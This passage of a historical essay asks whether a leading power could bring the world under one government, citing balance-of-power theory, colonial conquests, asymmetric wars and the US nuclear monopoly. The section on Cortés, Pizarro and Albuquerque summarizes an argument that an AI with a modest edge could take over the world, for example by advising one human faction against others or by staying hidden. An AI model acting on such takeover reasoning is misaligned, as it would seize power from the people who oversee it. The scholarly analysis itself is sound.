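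This is the best statistical support Waltz has, but it concerns whether coalitions formed, not whether they won. Napoleon beat or outlasted five coalitions, and by 1811 Europe could reasonably have been put on the list of systems that one state had come to dominate. Austria and Prussia both sent troops to help him invade Russia in 1812, as subdued states often do, and changed sides only after Russia had ruined his army.

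Ludwig Dehio, a German historian who wrote just after the Second World War, attributed the failed attempts to dominate Europe to the powers on its margins. The Ottoman Empire tied down Charles V, England and the Dutch used wealth from overseas trade to fight Spain and France, Russia defeated Napoleon, and the United States twice entered wars against Germany. These powers could expand where the continent's strongest army could not reach, so the would-be hegemon always faced more resources than Europe contained. Dehio wrote about land powers within one region, while another school of theorists studies the rise and fall of sea powers in the world economy. Thompson (2011), in *Dehio, Long Cycles, and the Geohistorical Context of Structural Transition*, argues that the two accounts fit together.

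An empire can create such newcomers by growing. According to Kaufman and colleagues, conquest brings an empire into contact with tribes that used to be out of range, and pressure from the empire gives those tribes a reason to form states of their own. But an outsider can also end a system of independent states by conquering it. Macedon was on the margin of Greece when it subdued the Greek cities, and Rome, which subdued them later, was farther away. Dehio's mechanism therefore works only if the outside power would rather see a continent divided than rule it, which he could take for granted in Europe. Britain and the United States mostly did prefer a divided Europe, although Stalin's Russia took half of it.

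European rulers were also bad at the things Qin did well. In a 2005 book comparing the two systems, Hui argues that European rulers raised armies through what she calls self-weakening expedients, such as hiring mercenaries, borrowing from bankers and selling public offices. Philip II of Spain defaulted on his debts several times despite having silver from the Americas. Conquests paid for with borrowed money added little to the conqueror's strength. After 1793, France conscripted its own citizens on a vast scale and made defeated countries pay for the next campaign, and it came closer to controlling Europe than anyone had for centuries. The contrast supports Hui's argument, although a single example is weak evidence.

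The English School adds that Europeans came to think of the balance of power as legitimate. The treaties signed at Utrecht in 1713 named it as a goal. In China, educated people generally regarded division as a disaster that should be ended, and later dynasties reunified the country several times. It is hard to tell whether these beliefs caused unity or division or resulted from them, since people who have lived for centuries in a unified empire or a divided continent will probably come to see that arrangement as natural.

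### A system with no outside

If Dehio was right about what saved Europe, a global system lacks that protection. The nearest substitute is a country already inside the system that has had little power. Japan could not keep a few American warships out of Edo Bay in 1853, but in 1905 it defeated Russia. China's growth since 1980 is a larger example. Such countries can play the part that Russia and the United States played in Europe if they have time to grow and the leading state does not stop them from catching up, as it could in Bostrom's scenario.

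The evidence on sea powers seems at first to support the same conclusion. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied five centuries of coalitions and found that states combined against the leading sea power much less often than against a state trying to dominate Europe. As power in the global system became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller. States were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it, and those alliances were larger. Levy and Thompson conclude that the theory of balancing applies to Europe and perhaps to some other self-contained continental systems, but not to the world's oceans.

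A global leader seems to attract allies, but this is weak evidence about how states would react to a conqueror. Levy and Thompson argue that states tolerated the leading sea powers because those powers wanted access to markets more than they wanted other great powers' territory. A leader that began to dissolve other governments would resemble Napoleon much more than Victorian Britain. The same caution applies to evidence from the United States since 1991.

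### From bands to one world state?

Bostrom's 2005 essay argues for unification from a historical trend rather than from regional cases. People once lived in bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now they also have regional unions and global institutions. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton.

In 1978 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, most of them villages. He counted 157 for 1976. He attributed the fall mainly to war, in which stronger units absorbed weaker ones, and projected that a single state would govern the world by about AD 2300.

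The predicted date of a single world government depends heavily on the curve used to project the decline in the number of political units. The fall from 600,000 units to 157 took about twelve halvings, or one every 250 years. Going from 157 to one would take a little over seven more. At the old average pace, the last merger would come in about AD 3800. For it to come by 2300, the number would have to halve about every 44 years. Carneiro had a reason to expect a faster pace, because the decline had sped up over time, but the number has risen since 1976, to almost 200.

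Most of the fall in the number of political units also came from mergers of very small ones. The drop from 600,000 to 1,000 accounts for more than 99 per cent of it, and could have happened without one great power conquering another. Villages merged because a chief or king could march to the next valley, which is little evidence about whether the United States could govern China.

Measuring states by size gives a different picture. The political scientist Rein Taagepera used historical atlases to measure the territory of large states since the Bronze Age. Chase-Dunn and Zhai summarize the pattern as empires becoming bigger and fewer, and note that those that rose quickly did not usually stay large for long. The peak sizes below are approximate, and the shares are of all land on Earth, including Antarctica.

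| State | Approximate date of peak | Million square kilometres | Share of world's land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assyria | 670 BC | 1.4 | 1% |
| Qin | 220 BC | 2.3 | 2% |
| Persia | 500 BC | 5.5 | 4% |
| Rome | AD 117 | 5.0 | 3% |
| Mongol Empire | late 13th century | 24 | 16% |
| British Empire | 1920 | 35.5 | 24% |
| Russia | today | 17 | 11% |

The record for the largest state by land area rose for 2,500 years, but today's largest state is smaller than the Mongol Empire was. The largest empire in history held a quarter of the world's land, and much of that was thinly populated. The largest share of the world's population under one state has not risen steadily either. Around 1800, roughly one person in three was a subject of the Qing emperor in China. India, now the most populous country, has fewer than one in five. Carneiro projected a single world state by 2300, but extrapolating from Taagepera's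 data puts it well over a thousand years later.

The number of independent countries has more than doubled since 1945. In *The Size of Nations* (2003), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore count 74 just after the Second World War, and the United Nations now has 193 members. The political scientists David Lake and Angela O'Mahony found in 2004 that the average territory of a state grew during the nineteenth century and shrank during the twentieth. Much of this change came from the end of colonial rule, which Chase-Dunn and Zhai trace in two waves, the first beginning with Britain's North American colonies in 1776. The break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia added about twenty more countries.

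Someone who believes in the long trend can answer that eighty years is a short time next to three thousand. They can add that legal independence is a poor measure of who makes a country's decisions, as Poland's position in the Cold War showed, and that members of the European Union have pooled powers that no conqueror could have taken from them. These points are fair, but governments join the European Union by treaty and can leave it, as Britain did in 2020. That differs from domination by one advanced state, so the union is not evidence that such domination would bring states under one government.

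Alesina and Spolaore offer a reason why the number of countries can rise or fall. A large country spreads the fixed costs of government over more taxpayers, but it also contains more people who disagree about language, religion or what to spend money on. Suppose each citizen's share of the overhead is 16 divided by the country's size, and disagreement leaves each citizen worse off by an amount equal to its size. Each citizen's total loss is then smallest in a country of size 4, where it is 4 + 4 = 8, compared with 10 in a country of size 2 or 8.

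New technology can make the best size for a country smaller or larger. If computers cut the overhead figure from 16 to 4, the best size falls to 2, because small countries can afford their own governments. If better communication makes it easier for people who differ to live under one set of laws, and cuts the cost of disagreement to a quarter of what it was, the best size rises to 8. Knowing that a technology makes administration cheaper is therefore not enough to predict whether countries will grow or shrink.

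Trade and security also affect how big a country needs to be. Singapore can be rich with a tiny home market because it sells to the whole world, and a small country needs less of an army when its neighbours are peaceful. A dominant power that keeps the peace and the sea lanes open therefore removes two of the main reasons for countries to be big, and there may well be more states while it is dominant. If it threatens other countries instead, it gives them a reason to merge.

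The model describes the size of country that citizens would choose, but the people of Chu were given no choice. Alesina and Spolaore note that rulers who live off taxes and do not have to please their subjects will want a larger country than the citizens would.

### What technology explains

At its height, in about 500 BC, the Persian empire was roughly four times the size that Assyria had reached less than two centuries before, though its armies and messengers still moved at the speed of horses, boats and men on foot. Persia's kings divided the empire among governors called satraps, linked them by a road with relays of riders, and left local laws, priests and landowners largely alone. Taagepera dated one of the great jumps in the size of states to about this time and attributed it to better ways of delegating power. Kaufman and colleagues also argue that administrative skill does much to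 determine how big and how stable an empire becomes.

Physical technology limits how large an area one government can rule. Nobody could have governed Canada and India from London using relay riders, as Persia did. The effect of geography depends largely on this technology. The Aegean was a serious obstacle to Persia when it invaded Greece, but a few centuries later the Mediterranean was the Roman Empire's main transport route. Mountains did not keep the Medes from uniting in Iran, and the cities of Sumer, on a flat plain, resisted absorption about as well as those of mountainous Greece. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography across their cases.

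In contrast to Persia, Britain gained better technology between 1920 and 1970 while its empire shrank. By 1970 it had jet aircraft, computers and nuclear weapons, but it ruled almost none of the quarter of the world it had held fifty years earlier. Two world wars had weakened it, and weapons had spread to its subjects. The people it governed had also come to think of themselves as Indians, Kenyans or Irish, and most governments had accepted that nations had a right to rule themselves. Robert Jackson, an English School theorist cited by Kaufman and colleagues, regards that international norm, alongside nationalist feeling, as critical to the end of the colonial empires. Ancient empires faced local loyalties too, as Assyria did in Babylon, but not mass nationalism or a world opinion that treated conquest as illegitimate.

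Qin, Assyria and Rome all fought enemies armed much as they were. Their victories show that a system of states can end without a large technological gap, through the victor's better organisation and the mistakes of those who might have stopped it. Because the gap was small, these cases are little evidence of what a very large one would do. A power whose weapons nobody could resist would not have needed to trick Chu or bribe the ministers of Qi, as Qin did, but it would still have needed magistrates to govern the conquered states.

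## What happened where the technology gap was widest?

From 1492, Europeans attacked many societies whose weapons were far behind their own. Spanish horsemen with steel swords rode down soldiers who had no horses or steel, and four centuries later British troops fired machine guns at men who charged on foot with spears. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman estimates that by 1914 Europeans ruled, or had at some point conquered, 84 per cent of the globe. If a wide lead in technology tends to produce a single government, the colonial record is the most likely place to find an example.

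### Three small armies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, according to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an AI Impacts essay by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had perhaps 200,000. Cortés fought and then allied with Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded, and in November he took the Aztec emperor hostage in the emperor's own palace. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own arrived to arrest him, he defeated it and enlisted the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan drove him out in mid-1520, inflicting heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and took the city after a three-month siege.

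Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with fewer than 170 men, just as a civil war between two brothers was ending. The winner, Atahualpa, came to meet him with a bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000. Pizarro's men ambushed the bodyguard, captured the emperor, collected a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, and killed him anyway. Pizarro then ruled through puppet emperors until one of them, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536. Manco's army of over 100,000 besieged 190 Spaniards and their allies in Cuzco for a year and failed to take it, although his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements elsewhere. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

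Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean, wanted ports rather than a land empire. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. Disease did not help him. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and made Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, a Portuguese dependency in 1515. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but his assault on Aden failed that year, so he never closed the old trade route through the Red Sea.

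Kokotajlo thinks these conquests show that a small force can sometimes take over a huge region with a minuscule share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the place and constant quarrels in its own ranks. On his account, its technology and cunning need only be somewhat better than its opponents'. He was arguing against the view that nobody could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He suggests they would have lacked experience of conquest. Spain had already subdued the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century, and Pizarro repeated Cortés's trick of capturing the emperor. An AI with a similar advantage over people might therefore take over without miraculous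 weapons, perhaps by advising one human faction in a war against the others.

### Allies, epidemics and the size of the gap

At the siege of Tenochtitlan, at most one soldier in eighty on Cortés's side was Spanish. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's guide to Bostrom's book, one commenter objected to using Cortés and Pizarro as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, because many local rebels had joined the Spaniards, wrongly expecting to keep a privileged place afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such help too, and that winning allies is part of how a small power takes over a large one.

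That is a fair answer, but it limits what the Mexican case can show about a dominant state. Tlaxcala joined Cortés to balance against Tenochtitlan, a hegemon it already feared, and misjudged which power was the greater danger. A country with an obvious and overwhelming lead in technology would be in Tenochtitlan's position, and could not present itself as a useful outsider. Cortés's method suits a newcomer that nobody yet regards as a threat, which might describe a hidden AI better than it describes the United States or China.

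Matthew Barnett, commenting on the AI Impacts essay, argued that disease was the main reason Europeans conquered the Americas. Smallpox and measles killed native Americans in enormous numbers while the invaders survived. In Africa, where tropical diseases killed Europeans, conquest of the interior had to wait until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that an empire with 10,000 times the invaders' strength would still be 1,000 times as strong after an epidemic destroyed 90 per cent of it, so its defeat would still need explaining. Barnett objected that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its power, because its chain of command collapses as well.

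The timing of the smallpox epidemic supports Kokotajlo's view. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only at the end of 1520, after Cortés had seized the emperor and won over Tlaxcala. Hoffman adds that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that enough Aztec warriors survived to fight for three months. He doubts that smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. He attributes much of the later fall in population to the conquest itself, since people who had fled from war or were doing forced labour far from home had fewer children. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew that concession after reading three long histories. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reports that his overall opinion has not changed. Disease probably made the conquest of Mexico much easier, but it cannot explain Afonso's conquests.

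A more damaging reply is that the gap was huge rather than modest. Another commenter quotes the military historian Bret Devereaux, who puts native American military technology thousands of years behind that of the Old World. He thinks horses, steel or disciplined formations would each probably have been enough alone, and that a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. If Devereaux is right, Mexico and Peru are evidence that a *huge* gap can overcome greater numbers. Of the three conquerors, only Afonso faced opponents near his own technological level, and he captured harbours rather than large territories.

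The conquistadors also had quite a few failures, contrary to Kokotajlo's claim that they did not have many to set against their successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in Mexico, lost nearly all his men on an expedition to Florida in 1528, and Hernando de Soto's larger expedition there fell apart after his death in 1542. In southern Chile the Mapuche destroyed the Spanish towns in their heartland after 1598 and stayed independent into the nineteenth century. They had no emperor to kidnap and no capital whose fall would end the war. Cortés and Pizarro took over governments that already collected tribute from millions of people, which is far easier than creating new ones, and the world as a whole has no such government to capture.

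### Did Europe have better weapons before 1800?

Many historians have explained Europe's expansion by a "military revolution". In Kinkel's (2019) summary, from a review of the book *Empires of the Weak*, the spread of guns and new kinds of fortress between 1450 and 1750 forced rulers to field larger and better-trained armies, and to build bureaucracies to run them. The armies this competition produced then supposedly beat everyone else's.

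J. C. Sharman, the political scientist who wrote the book, thinks this is wrong for the whole period before the Industrial Revolution. *Myths of military revolution*, an article making the same case, points out that European expeditions overseas lacked the features that defined the military revolution in Europe. The expeditions to Mexico and Malacca, for example, had no mass armies of drilled musketeers. Sharman explains the expansion partly by local allies but mainly by Europeans' willingness to submit to rulers in Asia and Africa whom they could not have beaten. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, asked for pardon and paid a fine. The Dutch accepted confinement to a small island at Nagasaki for two centuries in order to trade with Japan, and a Chinese commander drove them out of Taiwan in 1662.

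Technology gaps could close quickly. Portuguese castaways brought European-style guns to Japan in the 1540s. According to HistoryNet, Japanese generals at the battle of Nagashino in 1575 used firearms as skilfully as anyone in Europe.

By 1800, when industry had barely started outside Britain, Europeans already held 35 per cent of the globe. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman attributes this to their lead in gunpowder technology. He argues that competition alone doesn't explain how they got ahead in a technology the Chinese had invented, because other regions had wars too. His explanation is that western Europe's rulers were playing a winner-take-all tournament.

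In a simple version of his model, two rulers compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined military effort. If a unit of effort costs each of them 1, both do best to buy 25 units, so each expects 50 from the prize and pays 25 for it. If a unit costs the weaker ruler 4 because it is bad at raising taxes, it does best to buy 4 units, while the stronger ruler buys 16. The weaker ruler then has one chance in five of winning, so it expects 20, pays 16 and keeps 4. If setting up an army and a treasury costs another 5, the weaker ruler stays out, and the stronger one has nobody to arm against. Two equal rulers would each still come out 20 ahead after paying the 5, so they keep fighting.

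In Hoffman's account, rulers learn by fighting, so heavy spending on guns and warships produces better guns and warships. Western Europe had several rulers of similar strength who fought constantly. China often had no comparable rival, and early firearms worked poorly against the steppe horsemen who most threatened it. The technological lead that let Europeans conquer others thus came from Europe's failure to unite. A power that brought the whole world under one government would remove the rivalry that drove this innovation.

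Hoffman and Sharman disagree partly over definitions. Hoffman includes armed ships, fortresses, drill, supply, and even swords and pikes in "gunpowder technology", while Sharman argues against explanations based on the large modern army. Both positions are consistent with Portugal's success at sea, where its ships were good enough to make Asian merchants buy passes from it. On land in Asia, Sharman's argument is more convincing until the middle of the eighteenth century. Much of Hoffman's 35 per cent lay in the Americas and Siberia, where the defenders had few guns or none.

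Sharman's argument is weakest on India, which a review in StrategyPage complains he never properly explains. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 East India Company soldiers, most of them Indian, beat an army of around 50,000 after the Company had conspired with one of its leading generals. The Company then used Bengal's taxes to fund an Indian army with European drill and officers, which had well over 100,000 men by the early nineteenth century. Its success depended on superior methods, but also on Indian recruits and money, and on a bribe like those Qin paid to the ministers of Qi.

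### Steamships, quinine and machine guns

The technology gap is much less in doubt after 1800. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argued that new technology explains why Europeans could conquer so much so quickly, whatever their motives. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of an earlier article of his, singles out the river steamboat, which carried European guns deep into Africa and China. In the war of 1839 to 1842, China had no effective defense against the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer with a hull shallow enough for rivers.

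Quinine removed the protection malaria had given the African interior. An expedition in 1841 lost about a third of its Europeans, but in 1854 the crew of a British steamer took quinine every day during about four months on the Niger, and all of them survived. Machine guns and fast-loading rifles came later in the century. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army killed about 10,000 of its opponents and lost around 50 men.

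Even then, the advantage depended on where the army was and whom it was fighting. Princeton University Press's summary of Headrick's later book, *Power over Peoples*, gives two reasons why a superior technology can fail. It may work only in a particular environment, or the society under attack may respond unexpectedly. Steamboats, for example, are no use in mountains. The cost of conquest was also rising. The blog Restating the Obvious (2017), reviewing *The Tools of Empire*, notes that Headrick contrasts India, which Britain took cheaply, with Algeria, which France fought for soon afterwards at great cost. In 1896 Ethiopia destroyed an Italian army at Adwa with modern rifles and artillery, many of which it had bought from Europeans.

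These conquests produced several empires. Britain's, the largest, never covered as much as a third of the area that Hoffman credits to Europeans as a whole. The steamship and the machine gun gave Europeans a lead over Africans and Asians but not over one another. Less than three weeks after Omdurman, the victorious commander, Herbert Kitchener, took gunboats up the Nile to Fashoda, where a French officer had raised his flag with little more than a hundred men. Kitchener could have quickly annihilated them, but he talked to them instead because they had France behind them, and the two governments settled the matter. France backed down that November, largely because the British navy was stronger.

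The colonial record is poor evidence about a single leader, because several European powers shared the lead. Competition among them probably sped up conquest, since each feared that another would get there first, but it also gave the people they were conquering somewhere to buy guns. A lone leader would have no competitor to arm its enemies or to block its expansion, as Britain blocked France's at Fashoda in 1898. The nineteenth century does show that when several powers share a lead, even a very wide one, they divide the world.

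### Winning battles and keeping control

Most of these conquests did not last, even though the conquerors' weapons went on improving, as Britain's did while its empire shrank.

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Arreguín-Toft examined wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 1998. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its commitments elsewhere. He counted a war as asymmetric if the halved figure was at least five times the weaker side's. The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of these wars, and its share of wins grew over the period. The French Ministry of Defence's reading note *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), on his later book, reproduces the figures by half-century.

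| Period | Number of wars | Share won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

In the 2001 article Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, which makes the weak look more successful than they were. His measure of strength also leaves out technology, so Spain in 1532 would not have qualified as the stronger side against the Incas, who probably had more people. The table compares big countries with small ones, although in most colonial wars the bigger country also had the better technology.

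Arreguín-Toft explains the results by strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla war, targets the enemy's will to continue. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy. The weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which the strategies differed, and these wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. Typically, an army sought battles against guerrillas who avoided them.

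The growing share of wars in which the two sides took different approaches explains little of the rise in the weaker side's victories. Such wars rose from 5.9 per cent of the total in the first half-century to 22.2 per cent in the last. The weaker side won 63 per cent of them and 24 per cent of the rest, so the shift would add about 6 percentage points to its overall share of victories. The actual rise was 39 points. Nationalism and the spread of cheap modern rifles, which Arreguín-Toft mentions as rival explanations, probably contributed more than he allows.

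Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explains these defeats by what each side stood to lose. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. After 1946 it sent nearly 200,000 men against the Vietnamese communists and lost, and the United States later withdrew a force of 500,000. Neither country ran out of soldiers, and even at the peak of the ground war the Americans in Vietnam amounted to less than a quarter of one per cent of the population at home. The Vietnamese were fighting for survival, but they could not invade France or America, where the war was therefore one government programme among many. It competed for money with schools and hospitals and required conscription, and as it dragged on, voters and soldiers asked what it was for. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's point that guerrillas win such a war if they avoid defeat.

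Algeria fits the argument well. France had 400,000 men there and destroyed the rebel network in the capital in 1957, partly by torture. The torture turned opinion in France against the war, and Algeria became independent in 1962. Dictatorship does not remove the problem either, although it helps to hide casualties and silence protest. Portugal's rulers fought in Africa for thirteen years until their own officers overthrew them in 1974.

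Arreguín-Toft objects to Mack's claim that greater power means weaker resolve, because strong states often convince themselves that a minor war is vital. Britain fought the Boers of southern Africa because it believed that the route to India, and so the whole empire, depended on the outcome. The objection is sound, and it could also apply to a future dominant power. If that power's government believed that any unsupervised laboratory might produce a weapon capable of destroying it, the stakes would no longer be unequal, and it might go on fighting long past the point at which France or the United States gave up.

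A dominant power might also fight more brutally. Arreguín-Toft expects guerrillas to lose to an opponent that deliberately attacks civilians or destroys the guerrillas' hiding places. Russia finally subdued the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus in 1859 after felling the forests of Chechnya. Britain beat the Boers partly by putting their families in camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died.

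### If soldiers were machines

By a rough calculation, human armies could hardly hold the world by force. France kept watch over about 20 million people in Indochina with 15,000 men, or one soldier for every 1,300 people. About 8 billion people live outside any one leading country, unless that country is China or India. Garrisoning them at the same ratio would take 6 million soldiers, which a large state could raise. But that ratio was enough only while most people obeyed. In Algeria, France had about one soldier for every 25 inhabitants and still left. Matching that density across the world would take 320 million soldiers, roughly the population of the United States.

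Machines that could patrol, search houses and make arrests would change this, if factories could make hundreds of millions of them. They would also remove most of the pressures in Mack's account. No conscripts would die, so no families would protest. Mack describes mutinies, desertion and the murder of officers in the last years of the American army in Vietnam, and machines would do none of that unless somebody subverted them. He also says that occupying troops who spread out to hold territory become easy to attack, while troops who concentrate leave the rest of the country unguarded. An army of cheap machines could cover the whole country at once. It also would not need local recruits, who could change sides but on whom nearly every colonial government depended.

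Some of the difficulty of occupation would remain even with machines. The occupier would still have to tell guerrillas from farmers. Occupiers have usually relied on informers for this, though automated surveillance might replace many of them. Citizens of the leading country might object to what the machines did even if none of their own soldiers died. Cheap machines could also spread to the resistance, as rifles spread to Ethiopia. The leading country would have to keep its advantage in the weapons used for occupation as well as those used to win battles, and the occupation weapons may be much easier to copy.

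How much this matters depends on what the leader wants. France needed Algerians to work, pay taxes and accept French law, so a few thousand fighters in the hills could defeat those aims. The leader in Bostrom's scenario only has to keep rivals from catching up, so it could leave such fighters alone unless they could build advanced weapons.

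## What did the United States do when no rival could match it?

The European empires shared their lead with one another, but the United States has twice been alone in the lead. From 1945 to August 1949, no other country had nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no other country came near American military and economic strength. The United States did not bring the world under one government either time. How much this counts against the claim depends on why it didn't. If the United States could not have ruled the world, its restraint is little evidence of what a country that could would do.

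### How strong was the nuclear monopoly?

Few people at the time knew how many bombs the United States had. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a handful of officials could tell whether the number was five, fifty or five hundred. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official figures. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher ones, perhaps because the two series count unassembled parts differently.

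| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The thirteen American bombs of 1947 had a combined yield of 0.26 megatons, according to official figures, less than that of a single warhead on some of today's American submarine missiles. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

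The early bombs were also hard to use. Each weighed more than four tons, and a team of 39 men needed over two days to assemble one. Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry them. Jacob Battle, who has written about the early years of Strategic Air Command, the long-range bombing force, counts 22 of these aircraft in 1947. The command was at half strength and had no access to the bombs, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept. A B-29 could not fly from America to most Soviet cities and back, so it needed bases in places such as Britain, Egypt or Okinawa. Planners relied heavily on captured German wartime photographs to find targets. In January 1949 the command's new head, General Curtis LeMay, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed the mission as planned.

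In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, to be ready for war with any other power. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought this excessive. The stockpile passed 123 in 1949 and 466 in 1952.

In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the likely effects of a planned attack on 70 Soviet urban areas over about 30 days. Harmon, Rice and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assumed that every bomb would reach its target. They expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and temporarily reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, with the worst damage in oil refining. It would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender or lose control of its people, and most Soviet people would become more willing to fight. Soviet troops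 could still advance quickly into western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would slow them later.

The Soviet Union had just won a war against Germany in which it lost about 27 million people, ten times Harmon's estimate. A commenter on KatjaGrace's guide to *Superintelligence* argues that losing a few cities would probably not have crippled the country, since it had recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. Harmon's assumption about delivery was also generous. If 60 per cent of the bombs had got through and the damage had fallen in proportion, the industrial loss would have been about 20 per cent.

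Harmon and colleagues still wanted as many bombs as possible delivered early, because nothing else could damage the Soviet war effort so fast. In their account, the bomb would help to win a long war. Even if the Soviet Union had surrendered, the United States would have had about 180 million people to govern. Matching the number of troops per inhabitant that France later used in Algeria would have taken about 7 million soldiers, and the American army had fewer than a million by the middle of 1947.

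### The Baruch Plan

While it alone had the atomic bomb, the United States offered to give up its monopoly on certain conditions. Early in 1946 a panel under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, drafted a plan for Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The panel's most influential member was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The panel doubted that inspectors could police atomic plants run by national governments, because much of the work needed for atomic power is also needed for a bomb.

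The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. Countries would keep only the nuclear activities that posed no danger. Since no government would then have a legitimate reason to mine uranium, one caught doing so would have revealed that it intended to build bombs. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs, and no country would start the new arms race far ahead.

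President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the authority but added swift penalties for any country that broke the rules, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. He thought a treaty without certain punishment would be worthless. Acheson and Lilienthal thought Baruch's addition did more harm than good, because if a great power began to build bombs, the others would have to rearm or go to war, and no veto could stop them from doing either.

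The veto mattered to the Soviet government because most members of the United Nations were friendly to the United States. Without it, that majority could lawfully have authorised a war against the Soviet Union. The Soviet government was just as unhappy with the timetable, which would have required it to open its territory and submit its atomic work to the authority while the United States kept its bombs until controls were in place. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and agree on controls separately.

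Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, which is another form of Fearon's commitment problem. The Americans could not be sure that Stalin would admit inspectors after they destroyed their bombs, and Stalin could not be sure that they would ever destroy their bombs after he admitted inspectors. In December 1946 the United Nations commission on atomic energy approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

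Scholars disagree about why the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Another also attributes the failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he would probably have refused any version of the plan that stopped it.

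The Baruch Plan is the closest the United States has come to proposing a singleton. The international authority it proposed would have kept every state from acquiring the atomic bomb, the most dangerous weapon of the day, but would have had no general power to tax or allocate territory. The United States offered the plan as a bargain and did not try to impose it by force when the Soviet Union refused.

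### Russell's ultimatum

In articles published in 1945 and 1946, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States lead a federation with a monopoly of nuclear weapons and invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviets refused, the federation should increase the pressure, even at the risk of war, though he expected them to give in. He thought rival nuclear powers would sooner or later fight a nuclear war, which would be far worse than a war fought while only one side had the bomb. Russell later denied holding this view, then admitted in a 1959 television interview that he had.

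Russell's argument can hold even if a later war is not certain. Suppose an ultimatum has an even chance of causing a war that kills 30 million people, an expected loss of 15 million lives. Suppose also that without an ultimatum there is a one in ten chance of a later nuclear war that kills 500 million, an expected loss of 50 million. Judged by deaths alone, the ultimatum is better if it always produces a world authority that prevents the later war. If it does so only one time in four, it prevents 12.5 million deaths on average but causes 15 million. Russell's case depends heavily on what a war would have achieved. If it had gone as Harmon's committee expected, with Soviet armies in western Europe and the Soviet government still in control at home, the bombing alone would not have produced a world authority.

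Others wanted an attack without an offer of federation. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make bombs before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the Nagasaki bomb, also favoured preventive war.

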